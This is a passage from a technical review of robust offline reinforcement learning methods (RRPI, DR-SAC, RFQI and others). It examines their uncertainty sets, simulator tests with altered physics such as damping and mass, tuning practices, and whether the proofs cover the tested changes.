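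The best worst case over a set of models is hard to compute directly, so Lin and colleagues solve a sequence of easier problems. Each one subtracts a cost for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so that the reward at each step becomes $r(s,a)-\alpha\log\big(\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\big)$. On average, the added term is $-\alpha$ times the KL divergence between the two policies. The corresponding robust update first combines the Q-values of each next state into a soft maximum,

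$$M(s')=\alpha\log\mathbb E_{a'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,e^{Q(s',a')/\alpha},$$

which lies between their average under the reference policy and the highest of them. It then takes the worst case of $M$ over the models:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,M(s').$$

The update is a contraction, so repeating it converges to a unique $Q^*$. The best policy for this problem is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q^*(s,a)/\alpha}$, and it becomes the reference policy for the next problem.

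This regularization limits changes in the policy, while divergence regularization of the adversary limits changes in the kernel. Its effect also fades over successive rounds, unlike that of SAC's bonus. If the robust values stay at 7.12 and 7, $\alpha=0.12$ and the initial probabilities are equal, the short hop's probability is 73% after one round, 88% after two and 95% after three. In DR-SAC it would remain at 73% at this temperature.

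Lin and colleagues prove that the unregularized robust value never falls from one round to the next. The old policy is the reference policy in the new problem, so it has no penalty, and the best solution is worth at least as much as the old policy. Removing the penalty from the new policy's value can only raise it. They also conclude that the sequence converges to the best robust policy. To show this, they infer that the Q-functions converge from the fact that the average return does, which does not follow in general. For a rectangular set, the same inequalities hold in every state, which fills this gap.

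However, an ensemble is not a rectangular set. RRPI's update may use one model at take-off and another at landing, so its worst-case value may be lower than the value under any single model. The guarantee also assumes exact updates, but the program trains a network on sampled actions. It caps the Q-values at $1/(1-\gamma)$ to keep early estimates from growing too large.

RRPI's uncertainty set consists of the trained models, with no central model, and their disagreement determines its size. The size therefore depends partly on how many models the user trains. If their predictions varied independently around a common mean with a normal distribution, the lowest of five would on average lie 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten 1.5. Lin and colleagues describe the disagreement as a sign of limited data, so the set represents uncertainty about the environment that produced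 the data.

Disagreement among the models can miss even sampling error, because they all learn from the same records. If a hop has a true fall rate of 10% but the records happen to show four falls in 20 attempts, flexible models will all predict about 20%. Their predictions will agree, even though they are twice the true rate.

### Why models that fit the log can miss the changed system

| Algorithm | Centre or members of the set | What fixes the size | What the set stands for |
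|---|---|---|---|
| DR-SAC | Nominal kernel, estimated by an autoencoder | A radius chosen by trials in altered environments | Change after logging |
| RAMBO | Best-fitting model | A fixed weight and the coverage of the log | Ignorance |
| ROMBRL | Best-fitting model | A KL limit meant to include the logged environment | Ignorance, though motivated by robustness at deployment |
| RRPI | Several models fitted to the same log | Disagreement among the models | Ignorance |

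A model fitted to the log predicts what happened in the laboratory. Suppose one common hop occurs 10,000 times there, with clean landings, stumbles and falls in the proportions 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Models that fit these records will put the probability of a fall very close to 10%, since the sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. In the cold, a tenth of all hops change from clean landings to falls, which raises the probability of a fall to 20%. The laboratory records are about $10^{168}$ times less likely under a model that predicts this than under the best-fitting model. With only 100 records the factor would be about 47, so a set of models based on fit might still include the cold-weather kernel.

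More data therefore exclude the changed kernel from the set, as they did with Iyengar's confidence ball. The models agree best on the most common hops, so the exclusion is strongest there, even though a stiff knee affects those hops as much as any others. An ensemble may keep the robot away from unfamiliar postures, which may happen to help in the cold, but it does not protect against a change in the outcome of a familiar hop.

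Including some cold days in the log does not necessarily solve the problem. If half the records are from warm days and half from cold days, and the recorded state omits temperature and friction, every model will learn the average fall probability of 15%. The models would again agree, but none would be accurate for a cold day. One remedy is to train a separate model on each day's records, so that differences between the models reflect differences between days.

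One could also make a set like ROMBRL's large enough by hand. The KL distance between the cold-weather and laboratory distributions is 0.039 in the direction ROMBRL uses, so an average limit of 0.039 would admit a kernel in which every hop changed this much. The limit would then represent expected change, as the radius in DR-SAC does, and would have to stay fixed as the log grew.

A fixed ball has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't account for error in the estimate at its centre. If the autoencoder was trained on only three examples of a hop, DR-SAC still applies the same radius around a poor estimate. P²MPO's double minimum addresses both problems, but none of the neural algorithms above has an equivalent.

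Cross-domain offline learning combines a large log from one environment with data, usually much less, from the environment where the policy will be used. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) belongs to this line of work. The hopper's engineers could learn something about the direction and size of the change from even a few records collected in the cold, but not from any amount of laboratory data.

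## Tests in simulators with altered physical parameters

RFQI and DR-SAC have no guarantees as implemented, so the evidence for them comes from experiments. In each experiment, researchers train a policy on a log from a simulated robot with its standard settings. They then change one physical parameter of the simulator, such as the damping of a joint, and run the policy there without further training. They repeat this for several values of the parameter and plot the average return against the size of the change. If the method works, the robust policy's return falls later and more slowly than that of an ordinary policy trained on the same log.

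For the hopper with the cold knee, the engineers would train a policy on the laboratory log, then test it with the simulated knee's damping raised by 10%, 20% and 30%. Such tests are easy to repeat many times in simulation, and the experimenter knows exactly what has changed.

Changing one parameter at a time leaves out combinations. Cold weather may thicken the lubricant and weaken the battery at the same time, and a policy that handles either problem alone may fail when both occur. But testing every combination of six parameters with five settings each takes 15,625 tests, compared with 30 for changing one parameter at a time.

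An average return also doesn't show how a policy fails. In the Hopper task, a run lasts at most 1,000 steps and stops early if the robot falls. If a good run has a return of 3,000, an average of 1,400 could mean that every run ends about halfway, or that nearly half of the runs are good and the rest end almost immediately.

### Which methods faced changed dynamics

Lin and colleagues tested RRPI, a method that optimizes for a worst case, only in simulators with unaltered physics. They trained policies on 18 logs from D4RL, a public collection of datasets for offline learning, and ran them in the same three robot simulators that the logs came from. On a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100, RRPI averaged 89.1, and PMDB, a method that aims for good performance at an unfavourable percentile of the plausible models, averaged 88.2. RRPI scored higher than PMDB on 11 of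 the 18 logs. Lin and colleagues suggest that RRPI may therefore be more resilient to extreme changes in the transitions, but their tests included no such changes.

A version of RRPI that uses a randomly chosen model from the ensemble instead of the worst one scored lower on all 18 logs, by between 1.2% and 71.9%. Using the worst model in the ensemble thus helps even when the dynamics stay the same, which makes sense because the ensemble represents limited knowledge of the logged environment. The RAMBO scores in the same comparison, which average 68.0, also come from unaltered simulators, so they don't show how RAMBO performs under changed dynamics.

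Zhang and colleagues tested model-free double pessimism under changed dynamics, using randomly generated decision problems and the Classic Control tasks of OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of simulated environments. They report that their algorithm consistently outperformed existing methods over a wide range of perturbations and solved control tasks that earlier model-based robust methods solved with difficulty or not at all. These tasks are small. CartPole, for example, has four state variables, while the simulated robot Hopper has eleven. The version of the algorithm with a proof also stores a separate value for every state and action, which would be impossible for a robot like Hopper. The results are encouraging for small problems but do not show whether the method works for larger robots.

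The most detailed tests under changed dynamics are those of RFQI and DR-SAC.

### Logs, radii and error bands

Panaganti and colleagues tested RFQI on CartPole, Hopper and Half-Cheetah. In CartPole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. Hopper is a one-legged robot and Half-Cheetah a two-legged runner, both simulated with the physics engine MuJoCo. Cui and colleagues tested DR-SAC on Pendulum, LunarLander, Reacher, Half-Cheetah and a continuous version of CartPole. In Pendulum, a motor has to swing a rod upright. LunarLander is a landing craft with a main engine and side engines, and Reacher is a two-jointed arm that moves towards a target.

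| Algorithm and task | Log | Radii tried | Radius used |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFQI, CartPole | 100,000 transitions, 30% random actions | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RFQI, Hopper | "Mixed" log: 1 million transitions, 30% random actions | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RFQI, Hopper | D4RL: 1 million transitions from a partly trained controller | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.5 |
| RFQI, Half-Cheetah | D4RL: 1 million transitions from a partly trained controller | 0.2 to 0.6 | 0.3 |
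| DR-SAC, Pendulum | 1 million transitions, 50% random actions | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.5 |
| DR-SAC, Cartpole | 1 million transitions, 50% random actions | 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.75 |
| DR-SAC, LunarLander | 1 million transitions, 50% random actions | 0.25 to 1.0 | 0.25 |
| DR-SAC, Reacher | 1 million transitions, 30% random actions | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| DR-SAC, Half-Cheetah | 1 million transitions, 30% random actions | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |

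The radii for RFQI are total variation distances and those for DR-SAC are KL divergences, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

Panaganti and colleagues wanted more varied data for Hopper than for CartPole because Hopper has more dimensions. They trained the controller that produced the mixed Hopper log with motor commands limited to the range from −0.85 to 0.85, whereas the standard Hopper allows −1 to 1. The controller had therefore learned to hop with motors 15% weaker than normal, which matters for the later tests that changed the same range.

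Both papers draw bands of half a standard deviation on either side of the average. In the main text, Panaganti and colleagues describe their curves as averages over 20 runs with different random seeds, but in the appendix captions they describe averages over 20 episodes. Half a standard deviation is close to the 95% margin of error for the average if the 20 results come from separately trained policies. If they come from 20 episodes of one policy, the bands show only how much that policy's return varies between episodes, and a newly trained policy could differ by much more.

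Cui and colleagues average over 50 episodes, which gives a 95% margin of about 0.28 standard deviations. Their bands are therefore wider than necessary for comparing two finished policies, but they too leave out the variation between training runs. This variation can be large. For example, Lin and colleagues list a D4RL score for RAMBO of 56.7 on one log from a walking robot, with a standard deviation of 39.

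### Results by type of change

The table sorts the tests by what changed. "Ahead" means the testers reported that the robust algorithm kept a higher return than its ordinary counterpart as the change grew.

| Change | RFQI compared with FQI | DR-SAC compared with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Gravity, mass or length | Ahead: Hopper gravity, CartPole pole length | Ahead: Pendulum gravity, mass and length |
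| Friction or damping | Ahead: Hopper damping and friction. Tied: Half-Cheetah damping and friction | Ahead: Reacher damping, Half-Cheetah rear damping |
| Stiffness | Ahead: Hopper foot and leg, Half-Cheetah front and rear. Tied: Hopper thigh | Ahead: Half-Cheetah front joints |
| Actuator strength or noise | Ahead: CartPole force and random actions, Hopper random actions, Hopper motor range (mixed log), Half-Cheetah rear motor range. Tied: Hopper motor range (D4RL log) | Ahead: LunarLander engine power, Cartpole random actions |
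| Wind or sensor noise | No tests | Ahead: sensor noise in Pendulum, Cartpole and Reacher; LunarLander wind at most levels |

All of RFQI's ties occurred with D4RL logs. If we count Half-Cheetah's front and rear joints separately, RFQI was ahead in six of the eleven D4RL comparisons and tied in the other five. It was ahead in all seven comparisons that used logs Panaganti and colleagues recorded themselves. They present the ties as examples of a limitation, so there may be other ties that they did not include.

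### Gravity, mass and length

RFQI kept more of its return than FQI when Panaganti and colleagues changed the strength of gravity for Hopper. They do not list body mass among their parameters. Changing gravity is an imperfect substitute, because added mass makes a robot both heavier and harder to accelerate sideways, while stronger gravity only makes it heavier. A load on one part of the body would also shift the robot's balance.

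Cui and colleagues changed mass only in Pendulum, which has a single moving part. They report that DR-SAC's average reward was more than 40% higher than SAC's when mass changed by 120%, and 35% higher when length changed by 20%. DR-SAC was also clearly ahead when gravity changed by 40%. Returns in Pendulum are negative, with a good policy scoring about −150, so the percentages presumably refer to a smaller loss. A 35% improvement on −200 would then be −130.

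On the same task, the slower version of DR-SAC, which solves for $\lambda$ separately at each state-action pair, was no more robust than DR-SAC itself to changes in mass of up to 120%, and it did worse for changes in length of less than 30%. DR-SAC therefore seems to lose little robustness by using a network to supply $\lambda$, at least in a small task.

DR-SAC is more sensitive to its learned model of the dynamics. It outperformed SAC under changes in mass when its autoencoder had between 5 and 20 latent dimensions, but Cui and colleagues do not claim this for the other sizes they tried, 1 and 50. A diffusion model gave similar robustness but took at least 4.5 times as long to train as the autoencoder. With a normalizing flow, performance was unstable even in the unaltered pendulum.

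### Friction and damping

Damping resists a joint in proportion to its speed, so it is the closest match to a knee with cold, thick lubricant. Changing it also produced one of RFQI's largest gains over FQI. When Panaganti and colleagues changed Hopper's joint damping by 30%, RFQI scored about 3,000 points per run, almost as many as with standard damping, while FQI scored about 1,400. RFQI also scored higher than FQI when they added dry friction, which does not depend on speed and is absent from the standard Hopper.

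The algorithms performed alike on Half-Cheetah under the same two changes, although its log came from the same collection and from a controller trained in the same way. Panaganti and colleagues suspect that the data caused this. They argue that changing some parameters may make the problem very hard, especially if the log is not representative with respect to those parameters. They did not test this explanation with a different log.

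Hopper can also lose more reward than Half-Cheetah, because a fall ends a Hopper run and forfeits all later reward, whereas a Half-Cheetah run always lasts its full length. A slightly worse gait therefore slows Half-Cheetah only a little. The DR-SAC results are consistent with this. When the damping of Half-Cheetah's rear joints changed by up to 50%, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 points, while SAC gradually dropped below 5,950. The difference is about 6%, compared with more than a factor of two for RFQI on Hopper.

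In Reacher, Cui and colleagues raised the damping of both joints from 1 to as much as 7. They write that DR-SAC clearly outperformed SAC, but do not claim that it clearly outperformed the other three algorithms tested, FQI, RFQI and CQL. CQL, or conservative Q-learning, is an ordinary offline method that lowers the estimated values of actions missing from the log. Cui and colleagues left error bands out of the plot of these results because the bands overlapped too much to be readable.

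Overlapping bands do not rule out a real difference. At a damping of 2, the standard deviations for SAC and DR-SAC are both about 1.45, so their bands overlap unless the averages are at least 1.45 apart. But with 50 episodes each, even a gap of about 0.6 would be hard to explain by chance variation between episodes. Such a gap would still be evidence only about the two trained policies tested.

### Stiffness

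In these simulators, stiffness is the strength of a spring that pulls a joint towards a resting angle. The standard Hopper has no such springs, so the tests add them. With a stiffness of 15 in the foot joint, RFQI earned about 3,200 points and FQI about 1,400. As the spring in the leg joint was made stiffer, RFQI's return hardly changed at first and then declined more slowly than FQI's.

RFQI also did better in the leg test than two algorithms that learn by acting in a simulator. One was TD3, a standard actor-critic method, and the other was a "soft-robust" method, which trains on several models from the uncertainty set. Panaganti and colleagues dropped the soft-robust method from their other MuJoCo comparisons because it performed poorly there.

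The test with a spring in Hopper's thigh joint ended in a tie. The foot and leg tests used the mixed log, while the thigh test used the D4RL log. The tie could therefore mean that RFQI handles changes in the lower joints but not the upper one, or it could be due to the data. Testing all three joints with both logs would have separated these explanations.

Panaganti and colleagues changed the stiffness of the springs in the standard Half-Cheetah by a percentage of the normal value. In their first Half-Cheetah plot, which appears to be for the front joints, RFQI stayed at around 5,500 points while FQI dropped to 4,300 when the stiffness changed by more than 50%. In a similar test, DR-SAC's advantage over SAC reached 10% when the front stiffness changed by 80%.

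### Actuators, wind and sensors

One way to simulate a faulty motor is to sometimes replace the chosen action with a random one. With a 40% chance of replacement in CartPole, RFQI earned 75% more reward than FQI. It performed about as well as a soft-robust version of DQN, a standard method for tasks with a few discrete actions, even though the soft-robust method could collect data from several models and RFQI had only one log from the nominal simulator.

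Panaganti and colleagues also simulated weaker motors in the MuJoCo tasks by narrowing the range of motor commands. On Hopper, RFQI outperformed FQI when both were trained on the mixed log and tied with it when both were trained on the D4RL log. The mixed log came from the controller that had learned to hop with a narrower command range. Both algorithms used this log, so it did not directly favour RFQI, but RFQI's advantage appeared only when the data already reflected the kind of change being tested. The comparison with TD3 is less fair because TD3 did not learn from this log.

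The main actuator test of DR-SAC is LunarLander, where Cui and colleagues changed the power of the main and side engines together. With a 20% change, DR-SAC averaged 240 points and every other algorithm less than 180. With 30% less power, DR-SAC's reward was 9.8 times SAC's, which is the maximum improvement over SAC claimed in the paper's abstract.

The factor of 9.8 is a poor measure of the size of the improvement. LunarLander subtracts 100 points for a crash, so returns can be negative or close to zero, and a ratio becomes very large when the lower return is near zero. If DR-SAC still earned 240 points with 30% less power, SAC earned about 24. Adding 100 points to every run would not change which policy is better, but it would reduce the ratio to 2.7. The difference in points is more informative, and in this example it would be about 216, still a large gain.

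When Cui and colleagues added wind to LunarLander, DR-SAC had the highest average reward at most, but not all, wind levels. RFQI did worse in this test than FQI, its non-robust counterpart.

In Cartpole, DR-SAC consistently outperformed RFQI when some actions were random, especially when the probability of a random action was below 50%. With noise added to the observed states, DR-SAC's reward was over 75% higher than that of SAC and DDPG, an older actor-critic method, at two of the noise levels. DR-SAC also did best in Reacher at every level of sensor noise, and in Pendulum under heavy-tailed noise, which occasionally produces readings far from the true values.

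Sensor noise differs from the other changes because the robot moves as before and only the policy's information gets worse. An ambiguity set of transition kernels does not describe this directly. Randomly replacing some of the policy's actions does amount to changing the kernel, since each chosen action then leads to a mixture of its own outcomes and those of other actions.

### Tuning on the test conditions

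FQI and SAC have no radius to tune, so their robust counterparts had more chances to produce a good result. Panaganti and colleagues tried five radii per task, and Cui and colleagues tried between three and ten. Cui and colleagues chose the radius by its results in altered simulators, so they selected the policy partly on the test conditions.

Choosing the best of several policies produces an apparent gain even if the radius has no effect. If training runs differ only by chance and their returns are normally distributed, the best of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of five 1.16 and the best of ten 1.54.

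Given these figures, selection alone could explain RFQI's 1,800-point lead on Hopper with a spring in the foot only if the standard deviation between training runs were about 1,550 points. That is nearly half of RFQI's return, which seems too large. For DR-SAC's 350-point lead on Half-Cheetah, a standard deviation of about 7% of the return would be enough. In the D4RL scores that Lin and colleagues list for medium-quality Half-Cheetah data, the standard deviation is about 1% of the score for RRPI and 5% for RAMBO. Selection could therefore explain a good part of DR-SAC's lead, but probably not all of it.

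The researchers chose one radius per task, not one per physical parameter, which counts in their favour. RFQI used a radius of 0.5 for all of its Hopper tests, with both logs. A single lucky choice is less likely to help with changes in gravity, damping and springs as well as with random actions, although one unusually good policy could do well in several of these tests.

A stricter procedure would choose the radius using one kind of change, such as damping, and report the results for other kinds. Neither paper shows how the policies with the other radii performed, so it is hard to judge how much performance a user would lose by guessing the radius wrongly. In LunarLander, the best radius was the smallest that Cui and colleagues tried, so an even smaller one might have done better.

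### The choice of baselines

FQI is a good baseline for RFQI because the two algorithms differ only in the robust update and learn from the same logs. But it is the only other offline algorithm in Panaganti and colleagues' tests. TD3 and DQN learn by acting in the nominal simulator, so they avoid the problem of missing data and are hard to compare with a method that learns only from logs. The tests omit more conservative offline methods such as CQL, so they do not show whether ordinary conservatism about sparse data would have preserved the robots' performance just as well.

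Cui and colleagues include CQL in their LunarLander and Reacher experiments. On Half-Cheetah, they compare DR-SAC only with SAC because FQI and RFQI did badly there even without perturbations. Besides optimizing for the worst case, DR-SAC differs from SAC by computing its targets from generated next states instead of logged ones. Training DR-SAC with an uncertainty radius close to zero would show how much of its improvement comes from using generated states.

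When Cui and colleagues compared the two robust algorithms on Cartpole, LunarLander and Reacher, they gave RFQI the radius that worked best for DR-SAC, although RFQI measures the radius in total variation and DR-SAC measures it in KL divergence. In Cartpole, this radius was 0.75, which is outside the range that Panaganti and colleagues had searched. A total variation adversary with a radius of 0.75 can end the run with probability 0.75 at every step, which leaves an effective horizon of about 1.3 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL ball with the same radius contains no distribution at a total variation distance of more than 0.61. RFQI was therefore trained against a more powerful adversary than DR-SAC was, which may partly explain its weaker result in Cartpole.

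### Returns at the standard settings

A policy designed for changed dynamics usually has a lower return when the dynamics don't change, as in Shi and Chi's betting game. This loss may not appear in the robot tests, because neither the ordinary nor the robust policy is optimal there. A robust method may even find a better policy for the standard settings.

The published results do not show how large the loss is at the standard settings. Panaganti and colleagues note that TD3 does well near those settings and attribute this to the million transitions it collects by acting in the simulator. They do not state how much FQI earned in the unaltered Hopper, so we can't tell from their figures whether RFQI earned less there. Cui and colleagues trained all the Cartpole policies until they reached 500 points, the maximum, in the unaltered task, so their results would not show any loss at the standard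 settings.

The size of the loss under standard damping matters when choosing between two policies. Suppose a robust policy earns 1,600 points more than an ordinary one when damping changes by 30%, as RFQI did, but 150 points less under standard damping. It would be the better choice only if more than about 9% of runs had the changed damping. If it earned 800 points less under standard damping, the threshold would be 33%.

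### Independent replication

In both papers, the group that designed the algorithm also chose the tasks, logs and perturbations. Both groups have published their code, and Cui and colleagues used the RFQI code to test that algorithm on their own tasks. They found that RFQI was about as robust as DR-SAC in some cases but did poorly in others, including the unaltered Pendulum and Half-Cheetah tasks.

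Cui and colleagues suggest that the logs may explain the failures, because RFQI keeps to actions like those in the log and many of these were random. This may be part of the explanation, but RFQI had worked well in CartPole and Hopper with logs in which 30% of the actions were random, the same share as in their Half-Cheetah log. They did not investigate further.

SAC was also sensitive to the log, even when the dynamics stayed the same. In the unaltered Pendulum, Cui and colleagues compared versions of SAC with and without a separate network for state values. The two performed similarly on a log from a controller trained with SAC. On a log from a TD3 controller, the version with the extra network quickly reached about −150, while the other fluctuated and never got above −200.

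RFQI also took much longer to train than DR-SAC, needing 93 minutes compared with 4 in Cartpole and 238 minutes compared with 36 in LunarLander. Most of RFQI's training time went into the dual network. When Cui and colleagues gave that network fewer optimization steps per update, RFQI trained faster but performed worse even in the unaltered LunarLander.

These runs show that RFQI's performance does not necessarily carry over to new tasks and datasets. They do not replicate the original experiments, because they used different data and uncertainty radii. Half-Cheetah is the only MuJoCo robot in both papers, and RFQI learned from D4RL data in one and from a dataset with random actions in the other. Cui and colleagues did not test Hopper, where RFQI had its largest reported gains.

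## Whether the proofs describe what the tests measure

A robustness guarantee applies only to transition kernels inside the ambiguity set. Lu and colleagues describe this set as containing all possible transitions of the testing environments, and Cui and colleagues assume that the deployed system lies inside DR-SAC's KL ball. The tests changed physical parameters by known amounts, so we can calculate whether the resulting kernels lie inside these sets.

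### A heavier cart

Consider a simplified CartPole with no pole, in which a motor pushes a 1 kg cart with CartPole's force of 10 N for its time step of 0.02 s. Each push raises the cart's velocity by 0.2 m/s. If the mass rises to 1.2 kg, the gain drops to 0.167 m/s, so the next velocity is 0.033 m/s lower than in the log. Reducing the force to 8.3 N would have the same effect on this cart, and Panaganti and colleagues varied the force in their CartPole tests.

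The distance between the old and new kernels depends on how noisy the motion is. If each push also adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, a shift of $\Delta$ gives a total variation distance of $2\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma)-1$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function, and a KL divergence of $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$.

| Noise per push | Total variation distance | KL divergence |
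|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s | 0.13 | 0.056 |
| 0.02 m/s | 0.60 | 1.39 |
| None | 1 | Infinite |

The mass changes by the same amount in every row. With less noise, the next-velocity distributions of the light and heavy carts overlap less, so the distance between them grows. So even an engineer who knew exactly how much the mass would rise would need to know the noise level before choosing $\rho$.

The simulators in the RFQI and DR-SAC tests add almost no noise. In CartPole, Pendulum and the MuJoCo tasks, the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state, and only the starting position is random. In LunarLander, the engines vary slightly. The many random actions in the logs don't make the transition kernel random, because each record includes the action the controller actually took.

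In such a simulator, the heavier cart's transition kernel lies outside every total variation ball with a radius below 1 and every KL ball with a finite radius. The same holds for changes to gravity, damping or stiffness wherever they alter the next state. A total variation ball of radius 1 contains every possible kernel, so it would be useless. Panaganti and colleagues used radii of 0.3 and 0.5, so their theorem gives no guarantee for the changed physical parameters in their tests, even if all its other assumptions hold.

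In the tests with random actions, by contrast, a CartPole action might have a 40% chance of being replaced by a random push to the left or right. On average, half of the replacements match the original action, so the new kernel is at a total variation distance of 0.2 from the nominal one. The new kernel is well inside RFQI's ball of radius 0.5 but outside every KL ball, because the nominal kernel never produces the result of the opposite push.

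Noise brings the heavier cart inside the ball, but the ball also contains much worse changes. At a noise level of 0.1 m/s, a total variation ball of radius 0.13 includes a kernel that throws the cart off the track in 13% of all pushes. A policy that is robust over this ball has to prepare for the cart to leave the track about every 7.5 pushes, or 0.15 seconds, when the real change only makes the cart a little sluggish.

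A KL ball fits the noisy cart better. If the value of a state rises linearly with velocity, the worst distribution in a KL ball of radius 0.056 is the same normal distribution shifted by 0.033 m/s in the harmful direction, which is the size of the shift caused by the added mass. KL sets can therefore describe a physical change well when the system is noisy and the change is small compared with the noise, but the simulated robots are not noisy.

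### Measuring distance in metres per second

A Wasserstein ball avoids the problem with deterministic kernels. Shifting every next velocity by 0.033 m/s produces a Wasserstein distance of 0.033 m/s whether the noise is 0.1, 0.02 or zero, so the engineer can choose the radius from the expected change in mass alone.

This ball also contains dynamics other than those of the heavier cart. It lets the adversary change the velocity by 0.033 m/s in either direction after every push, as if an extra force of 1.67 N always acted in the worst direction. The usual Wasserstein distance limits only the average size of the change, so the adversary could instead change the velocity by 1 m/s after one push in thirty and leave the other pushes unchanged.

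For a robot, the distance has to combine angles and speeds, and someone has to decide how many degrees count as much as one radian per second. The right radius also varies from state to state. Thicker lubricant in the hopper's knee has no effect while the joint is still, and its effect grows with speed, so a single radius large enough for fast movements is too large for slow ones. The theory allows a different radius for every state-action pair, but then the engineer needs a physical model of the change to set the radii.

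With a deterministic next state and a smooth value function, the worst case over a small Wasserstein ball is roughly the nominal value minus the radius times the steepness of the value function at that state. The policy therefore learns to avoid states where a slight deviation would greatly reduce the value. For changes in friction or mass, this seems closer to what an engineer wants than protection against a fixed chance of collapse. Neither RFQI nor DR-SAC uses Wasserstein sets. The method by Huang and colleagues allows them, but it needs further runs in the environment that produced the logged data.

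### One mass for every push

A set with suitable distances would still be rectangular. In the cart example, if the ball were replaced by a much smaller set containing only masses between 1 and 1.2 kg, the adversary could still choose a different mass for each state-action pair.

Suppose the policy pushes right and left in turn to keep the cart near the centre. At 1 kg, the pushes change the velocity by +0.2 and −0.2 m/s, and at 1.2 kg by +0.167 and −0.167 m/s. They cancel in both cases, as they would at any fixed mass. The rectangular adversary can choose 1 kg for pushes to the right and 1.2 kg for pushes to the left, so each pair of pushes adds 0.033 m/s to the right. After two seconds, or 50 pairs, the cart is moving to the right at 1.67 m/s.

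Making the adversary keep the same choice over time would not help, because that choice already assigns different masses to the two kinds of push. A robust policy would therefore guard against a drift that a heavier cart doesn't have.

The guarantee would be valid for this set, because the set contains the kernel with 1.2 kg everywhere. The policy would do at least as well on the real cart as in the worst case, and probably much better. The balls in the experiments don't give a valid guarantee, because they leave out the kernel that the researchers tested, even though they are too large in some directions.

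A physical parameter that is the same everywhere also makes memory useful. In the simulator without noise, a policy with memory could infer the mass from a single push and adjust all its later pushes. RFQI and DR-SAC train policies that see only the current state. The tests compare them with ordinary policies that have the same limitation, so the tests don't measure how much of the lost return a policy with memory could recover.

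### A robust update that only shortens the horizon

If the tested changes lie outside RFQI's ambiguity set, we need to know what RFQI computes in a deterministic simulator. We derive this below from its update formula; it is not a theorem from the paper.

Let $v$ be the value of the only possible next state. With a fail state, the total variation dual is the maximum of $\min(v,\eta)-\rho\eta$ over the cap $\eta$. As long as $\eta$ is below $v$, raising it by one unit adds $1-\rho$. Above $v$, each further unit costs $\rho$. The best cap is therefore $v$ itself, the worst case is $(1-\rho)v$, and RFQI's exact update becomes

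$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\max_b Q(s',b).$$

This is ordinary fitted Q-iteration with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-\rho)$ instead of $\gamma$. With the values from the Hopper and CartPole experiments, $\gamma=0.99$ and $\rho=0.5$, the new discount factor is 0.495 and the effective horizon falls from 100 steps to two. For Half-Cheetah, where $\rho=0.3$, the discount factor is 0.693 and the horizon is 3.3 steps. The formula contains no information about mass, damping or springs. The best robust policy is the one that does best in the unaltered simulator over this very short horizon.

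The derivation works only if the total variation ball includes next states that are impossible under the nominal kernel. Under the narrower definition in earlier papers, a ball around a deterministic kernel would contain only that kernel, and RFQI would be ordinary fitted Q-iteration with the original discount factor. The fail-state formula uses the larger ball by setting the lowest value to zero.

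*On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) supports the equivalence. It considers all kernels that follow the nominal one with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and an arbitrary distribution with probability $\varepsilon$. It proves that the policy with the best worst case over this set is the optimal policy for the discount factor $(1-\varepsilon)\gamma$, and that the two values differ only by a constant. For a deterministic kernel, this set has the same worst case as a total variation ball of radius $\varepsilon$, because a distribution lies in the ball exactly when it gives the usual next state a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The result does not need a fail state. Without one, the adversary moves probability to the worst real state, so every robust value exceeds the value under the lower discount factor by the same constant,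 and the best policy does not change.

However, Hu and colleagues treat a lower discount factor as protection against limited data, and let $\varepsilon$ shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt N$ as the log grows. They call this pessimism coarse because a single number affects all state-action pairs alike. Their experiments on robot tasks used discount factors between about 0.89 and 0.99, far above 0.495. They also restate a bound on how much return can be lost by planning with a lower discount factor than the one used for evaluation. For 0.495 in place of 0.99, the bound is 98 out of a possible 100, though they note that it is usually very loose.

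Their tests show that the discount factor can matter a lot even when the dynamics stay the same. One of the algorithms they tested was BCQ, on which Panaganti and colleagues based their code. Its training data were 50 Hopper runs from a partly trained controller and 100 fragments of random behaviour. Lowering the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 raised BCQ's score from 1.0 to 41.6, where 100 is expert performance. Without the random fragments, the same change lowered the score from 52.8 to 40.3.

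Part of RFQI's lead over FQI on logs with many random actions could come from the shorter horizon. Hu and colleagues' results explain the lead in the damping test less well. The Hopper log for that test came from a partly trained controller without added random behaviour, and in their experiments a lower discount factor did harm on that kind of log. But their log was much smaller, with 50 runs compared with the Hopper log's million transitions.

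### How the neural version may differ

A horizon of two steps seems too short for the results that Panaganti and colleagues report. At a discount factor of 0.495, a reward seven steps ahead counts for less than 1% of an immediate one. A step in Hopper lasts 0.008 seconds, so the exact algorithm would give almost no weight to rewards more than 0.06 seconds ahead. In CartPole, a fall 20 steps ahead would change the value of an action by about two millionths, a difference that a neural network could hardly learn.

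Restricting the policy to logged actions may compensate for the short horizon. Most actions in the CartPole log came from a trained controller, so a generative model that imitates them already keeps the pole up fairly well. The Q-networks then only have to choose among reasonable actions.

The dual network is another possible reason. The derivation assumes that its output $g(s,a)$ equals the next-state value $v$ exactly. If $g$ is too high, each unit of error lowers the target by $\rho$, and if it is too low, each unit lowers it by $1-\rho$. At $\rho=0.5$, the two cases combine into

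$$\min(v,g)-\rho g=\tfrac12 v-\tfrac12|v-g|.$$

The neural version thus shortens the horizon and subtracts half of the dual network's error. A smooth network makes its largest errors where similar states and actions lead to very different values, such as where a slightly longer hop ends in a fall.

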